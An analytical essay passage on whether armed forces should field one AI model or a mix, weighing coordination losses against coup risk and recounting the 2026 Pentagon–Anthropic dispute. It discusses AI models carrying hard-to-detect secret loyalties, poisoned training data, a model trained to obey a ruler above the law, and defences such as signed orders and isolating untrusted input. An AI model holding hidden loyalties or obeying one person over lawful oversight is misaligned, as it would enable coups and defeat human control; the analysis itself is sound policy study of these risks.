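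When every unit runs the same model, a flaw needs only one repair, which the state can send to the whole force. But until the repair is ready, every unit is exposed, and a commander's only safe option may be to halt them all. With two models, he could pull back the affected half and keep fighting with the other, provided the enemy's method doesn't work on both. Jamming may also keep repairs from reaching the units that need them most. A faulty repair could disable every unit at once, though a state can lower that risk by updating a few units first.

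Many defences don't depend on the model. Artillery units can refuse any order that lacks a valid electronic signature, however persuasive its wording. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an AI agent can do and keep untrusted information away from the part that decides on actions. A state can fit its units with both cameras and radar, so that a painted roof is not enough to hide a tank. These measures would protect a single-model force without the coordination losses that Tessera and colleagues found in mixed teams, though they do little about poisoned training data.

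A state could also run one model in the field and keep another provider's model in reserve. Unless it had tested the reserve with its own weapons and networks and practised the switch, the replacement would take months. A reserve would protect well against slow dangers, such as a provider's withdrawal or the discovery of poisoned data, while still letting all units run the same model at any one time. It would not help against an attack that disables the force in the first hour of a war, before anyone can make the switch. Protecting against such an attack requires having the other model in the field already.

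## The pressure toward a single model

A state that keeps a second model in reserve still fields only one at a time, and there is an argument that every state will end up doing this. Copies of one model fight better together than different models do, and small advantages in fighting power decide wars. A state that mixes its models will therefore tend to lose to a state that doesn't, so each government will settle on a single model, whatever that does to the risk of a coup. (Rival governments would settle on different ones, since nobody wants to run the enemy's model.)

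Both premises are partly true, but the conclusion follows only if governments choose their forces mainly for how well they fight, and many have not.

### How much a small advantage is worth

The evidence that copies of one model cooperate better is modest. Tessera and colleagues' mixed teams scored about a third lower on coordination, partly because some of the models in them were weaker. In Yuan and colleagues' game, the gap almost disappeared once both models followed the same procedure. Nobody has measured the loss from mixing models in anything like an army. Suppose a state loses a tenth of its fighting power this way.

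How much that tenth matters depends on the kind of war. McMahon and Slantchev's game gave an army of strength S a chance of S/(S + T) against an enemy of strength T. Luck matters so much in such a war that an army three times as strong as its enemy still loses one time in four. Raising both strengths to a higher power, as in S⁵/(S⁵ + T⁵), describes a war that the stronger side nearly always wins. The table gives the chance of winning before and after a state loses a tenth of its strength.

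| | Luck counts for a lot (power 1) | Strength counts for a lot (power 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Enemy equally strong** | 50% → 47.4% | 50% → 37.1% |
| **Enemy a third as strong** | 75% → 73.0% | 99.6% → 99.3% |

A small advantage matters a great deal only when the two sides are nearly equal and the stronger one usually wins. A state that mostly fights weaker enemies therefore gives up little by mixing AI models.

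Past wars look more like the left column. Most of the variation in Biddle and Long's casualty ratios remained unexplained, though errors in their data would also leave variation unexplained. Iraq fought badly for most of six years and still did not lose to Iran. This is a guess, but AI-operated forces might fight much faster and leave the weaker side no time to improve, which would make a small early advantage matter more.

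Rulers have also accepted losses far greater than a tenth. Talmadge attributes this to regimes guarding first against whatever most threatens their own survival, which is often their own officers. Other states punish the resulting military weakness slowly and unevenly. Mobutu's Zaire and Asad's Syria lasted for decades with heavily coup-proofed armies, while South Vietnam lost to the North and disappeared. The pressure toward one AI model should be strongest in states that, like South Vietnam, have a dangerous enemy next door and no time to adapt.

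### Quality, testing and dependence

Differences in quality between models are probably a stronger reason to use a single model than coordination is. The models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition differed so much in security that a state giving half its units one of the weaker ones would be at a disadvantage even if all its units cooperated perfectly.

However, the best model changes often. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that "every month this industry changes" and concluded that the Pentagon needs several models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). These changes are a good reason to contract with several companies and switch between them, but a weaker reason to run their models side by side, because at any moment the state would still want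 the best one everywhere.

Michael also said that different models suit different missions. If so, the best model for a scouting drone may not be the best one for a planning staff, and a force could end up with a mix of models for reasons unrelated to coups. But every battalion would use the same drone model and the same headquarters model, so a secret loyalty in the drone model would reach every battalion's drones. To hinder a plotter, a state has to give different models to units that do the same job.

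That takes a lot of testing. A force with ten kinds of machine and one model has ten combinations to check. If three battalions each have all ten kinds but run different models, there are thirty, not counting tests of how the models work together. Security checks on the companies also take time. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret projects, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's lawsuit against the government.

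Fear of dependence pushes armies away from a single model, since a supplier can fail for reasons that neither it nor the army controls. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company switched both off for all its customers and restored them only after the department lifted the order on 30 June, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress. An army using either model through the company's own service could have lost it for more than two weeks because of a trade rule.

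### A break-even rule

A government could in principle weigh the lower risk of a coup against the higher risk of defeat. Mixing pays if

cut in coup probability × harm of a coup > probability of war × rise in the chance of defeat × harm of defeat

All the probabilities have to cover the same period, say ten years. Suppose mixing raises the chance of losing a war by 3 percentage points, and a coup would be as harmful as a defeat. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.10 × 3, so mixing is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of a coup by more than 0.3 points. If the chance of war is 50 per cent, it has to cut that probability by more than 1.5 points.

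A coup and a lost war are rarely equally harmful. A coup would probably be much worse for a rich democracy that fights far from home, but defeat would be worse for a small country whose neighbour wants to annex it.

| Cut in coup probability needed | 10% chance of war | 50% chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| **Coup twice as harmful as defeat** | 0.15 points | 0.75 points |
| **Equally harmful** | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
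| **Defeat three times as harmful as a coup** | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |

If a state with a single model faces a 1 per cent chance of a coup over the decade, mixing models can't cut that chance by 1.5 points. By this rule, if that state also has an even chance of going to war, it should run one model unless it thinks a coup is clearly worse than defeat.

In the earlier example of three battalions, using three models instead of one cut a plotter's chance of controlling two battalions by 4.3 percentage points. That was enough to justify mixing models in every case in the table except the last. But if the plotter needed only one battalion, mixing raised his chance of success, so it would not be worthwhile whatever the battlefield figures. The decision may therefore depend less on how well the models cooperate than on whether the loyal battalions would resist.

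The rule also ignores the possibility that a weaker force may tempt an enemy to attack. Suppose a state with one model has a 10 per cent chance of war and would lose 30 per cent of the time, while the same state with mixed models has an 11 per cent chance of war and would lose 33 per cent of the time. Its chance of suffering a defeat rises from 3 to 3.63 per cent, so the cut it needs is 0.63 points, about twice what the simple rule gives.

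Common-mode failure can change the result in either direction. In the earlier example of two models whose failures were correlated, a state that can hold out with half its force cuts the risk of losing to an attack on its models by 3.6 points if it mixes. That outweighs the 3 points it loses through poorer cooperation, so it should mix even if it has no fear of a coup. A state that needs more than half its force raises the risk by the same 3.6 points, for a total of 6.6, and at a 10 per cent chance of war has to cut the risk of a coup by 0.66 points. (Adding the two effects is only roughly right, because a force that an attack has already disabled can't also lose through bad coordination.)

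Nobody can estimate these numbers with any confidence, but the harm that mixing does to coordination is easier to estimate than the protection it gives against a coup, because officers can see two models miss their timing in an exercise. A fall in the chance of a coup from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent can't be observed. Officials who have to justify a budget will tend to give more weight to the harm they can measure, so a state may settle on one model even where the rule favours mixing.

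### Who wants a mixed force

The rule is based on harm to the state, but the person choosing may care more about harm to himself. Rulers coup-proof human armies because they can't make every officer loyal.

In human armies, a ruler's fear of a coup usually worked against military effectiveness. A ruler who could have one model trained to obey him above the law would not face that conflict. His whole force would be loyal and would fight as well as copies of one model can. Mixing models would weaken it and might leave some units with a model that refused his orders. Fear of a coup and military effectiveness would both lead him to use the one obedient model, and only people outside his government would have a reason to object.

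This holds only if he can be sure whom the model serves. He has to trust the head of the company or state laboratory that built it. An auditor may not reassure him, because narrow secret loyalties are hard to detect. A suspicious ruler may therefore buy a second model for the same reason that Saddam created a Special Republican Guard to protect him from the Republican Guard. He would design the mixture to stop everyone except himself.

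Legislatures, courts and voters have the most to gain from a mixture of models that can stop a ruler. But they also need models that refuse unlawful orders, and providers that a president can't replace one by one until all of them comply. A legislature could write these conditions into the law that funds the force. It would have to act early, since the executive usually chooses the equipment and judges are reluctant to interfere in wartime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an appeals court denied Anthropic urgent relief in its case against the Pentagon partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

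### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

From July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with four AI companies, but for months its classified networks used only the models of Anthropic, which had arrived there first. Palantir had built Anthropic's Claude into the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon approved a second company, xAI, for classified work only in the last week of February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Michael later called the reliance on one model a mistake. The Pentagon had a single model because one company was ready before the others, and none of the officials involved seems to have wanted a single model because its copies cooperate better.

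In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon was preparing GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, and wanted to put Claude on it. It asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree.

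Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, arguing that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant and AI can now assemble them into a picture of any person's life. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. According to him, the Pentagon had threatened both to label the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove the limits. He thought these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

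Pentagon officials thought that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Michael said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises his second argument from the court's opinion. Michael worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working, because the company could alter the model's parameters and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic said that the episode was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

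Michael worried about a company's power over the models it supplies, and Anthropic worried about what a government could do with a model that comes without limits. Forethought's report on coups considers both kinds of actor, though the dispute itself was not about coups.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then relied on two different laws to apply the label, and the courts split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation because she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the government's lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

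On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a company's motives don't matter if it can change how its product works. Anthropic will keep that ability, because it trains each new version of Claude and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The dissenting judge warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

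The majority's reasoning about new versions would apply to any company that trains a model for an army. A government that accepts this reasoning has grounds to distrust all its suppliers, and could respond by building its own model or by making sure no single company's model runs everywhere.

### Moving to other models

In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In mid-March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing those in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

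In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. The agreements are meant to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalising the details. The eight suppliers provide fewer than eight independent models, since Oracle and Amazon Web Services, for example, largely sell the computing power that runs other companies' models.

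GenAI.mil grew quickly over the same months. It opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August.

Removing Claude from classified work took longer than the Pentagon had planned. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved months before. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with the matter who said that staff were still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that it was part of Maven. The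 accounts conflict. Michael had an interest in making the change look easy, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had moved most of Maven's functions and left a few until the end.

On 5 October, just over seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay proved that such systems are "not just plug and play".

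Some users had not wanted to change. A former senior official described concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, and another source said that staff used Claude throughout the dispute. Michael reported the opposite, that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which doesn't connect to an email inbox or allow users to build agents, so the comparison reveals little about the models. (The Pentagon's May announcement claimed that users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there.)

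Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir sells Maven, so he had a strong incentive to say this, though no public evidence contradicts him. The case suggests that an armed force can replace its main model during a war, but only slowly. The difficulty of replacing a model also favors whichever one was adopted first, even if its rivals catch up. This pushes a state toward a single model whether or not different models work well together.

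### Spare suppliers and mixed forces

The Pentagon now has several AI suppliers, but this does not give it a mixed force, in which different models run different units at the same time and have to act together. A state can have interchangeable suppliers, any of which can take over a job from another, and still use one model for every unit.

Interchangeable suppliers, like a model kept in reserve, protect a state if one company withdraws. They do much less against a coup, which can be over in hours, whereas the Pentagon's switch took seven months. Spare suppliers do help before a coup, because their models can audit the one in use and a plotter has to worry that the state will replace the model he has corrupted.

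GenAI.mil runs three models, but each user chooses one and asks it for help with planning, logistics or administration. The models do not have to act together, so the platform provides no evidence about whether they could. Using different models across an armed force might make a plotter doubt that the several units needed for a coup would move, but GenAI.mil does not create this doubt.

Contract terms might have been another source of variety. If one provider forbids a use that another allows, a president who wants that use has to go to the second, and the first may object in public. But since January the Pentagon has required the same "any lawful use" term from every supplier. Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February that he shared Anthropic's limits on military use, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lawful use in general. Contractual limits were weak protection anyway. Judge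 Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its limits and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A limit trained into the model would protect more, but the appeals court's majority treated such limits as a risk.

The American government has access to a wider variety of AI models outside the armed forces. Under an agreement announced on 27 October, Congress, the courts and civilian agencies can buy Claude at a discount, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). A legislature that suspected a coup could therefore take advice from a model that the Pentagon doesn't use. Nobody seems to have intended this, and it would not protect the legislature from armed force.

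A government that wanted a mixed force would also have to know which model is inside each product it buys. The Pentagon had no quick way to find out. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth had excluded Claude completely to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of it by each main contractor. Without this information, an army could buy from eight companies and still field units that nearly all depend on the same model.
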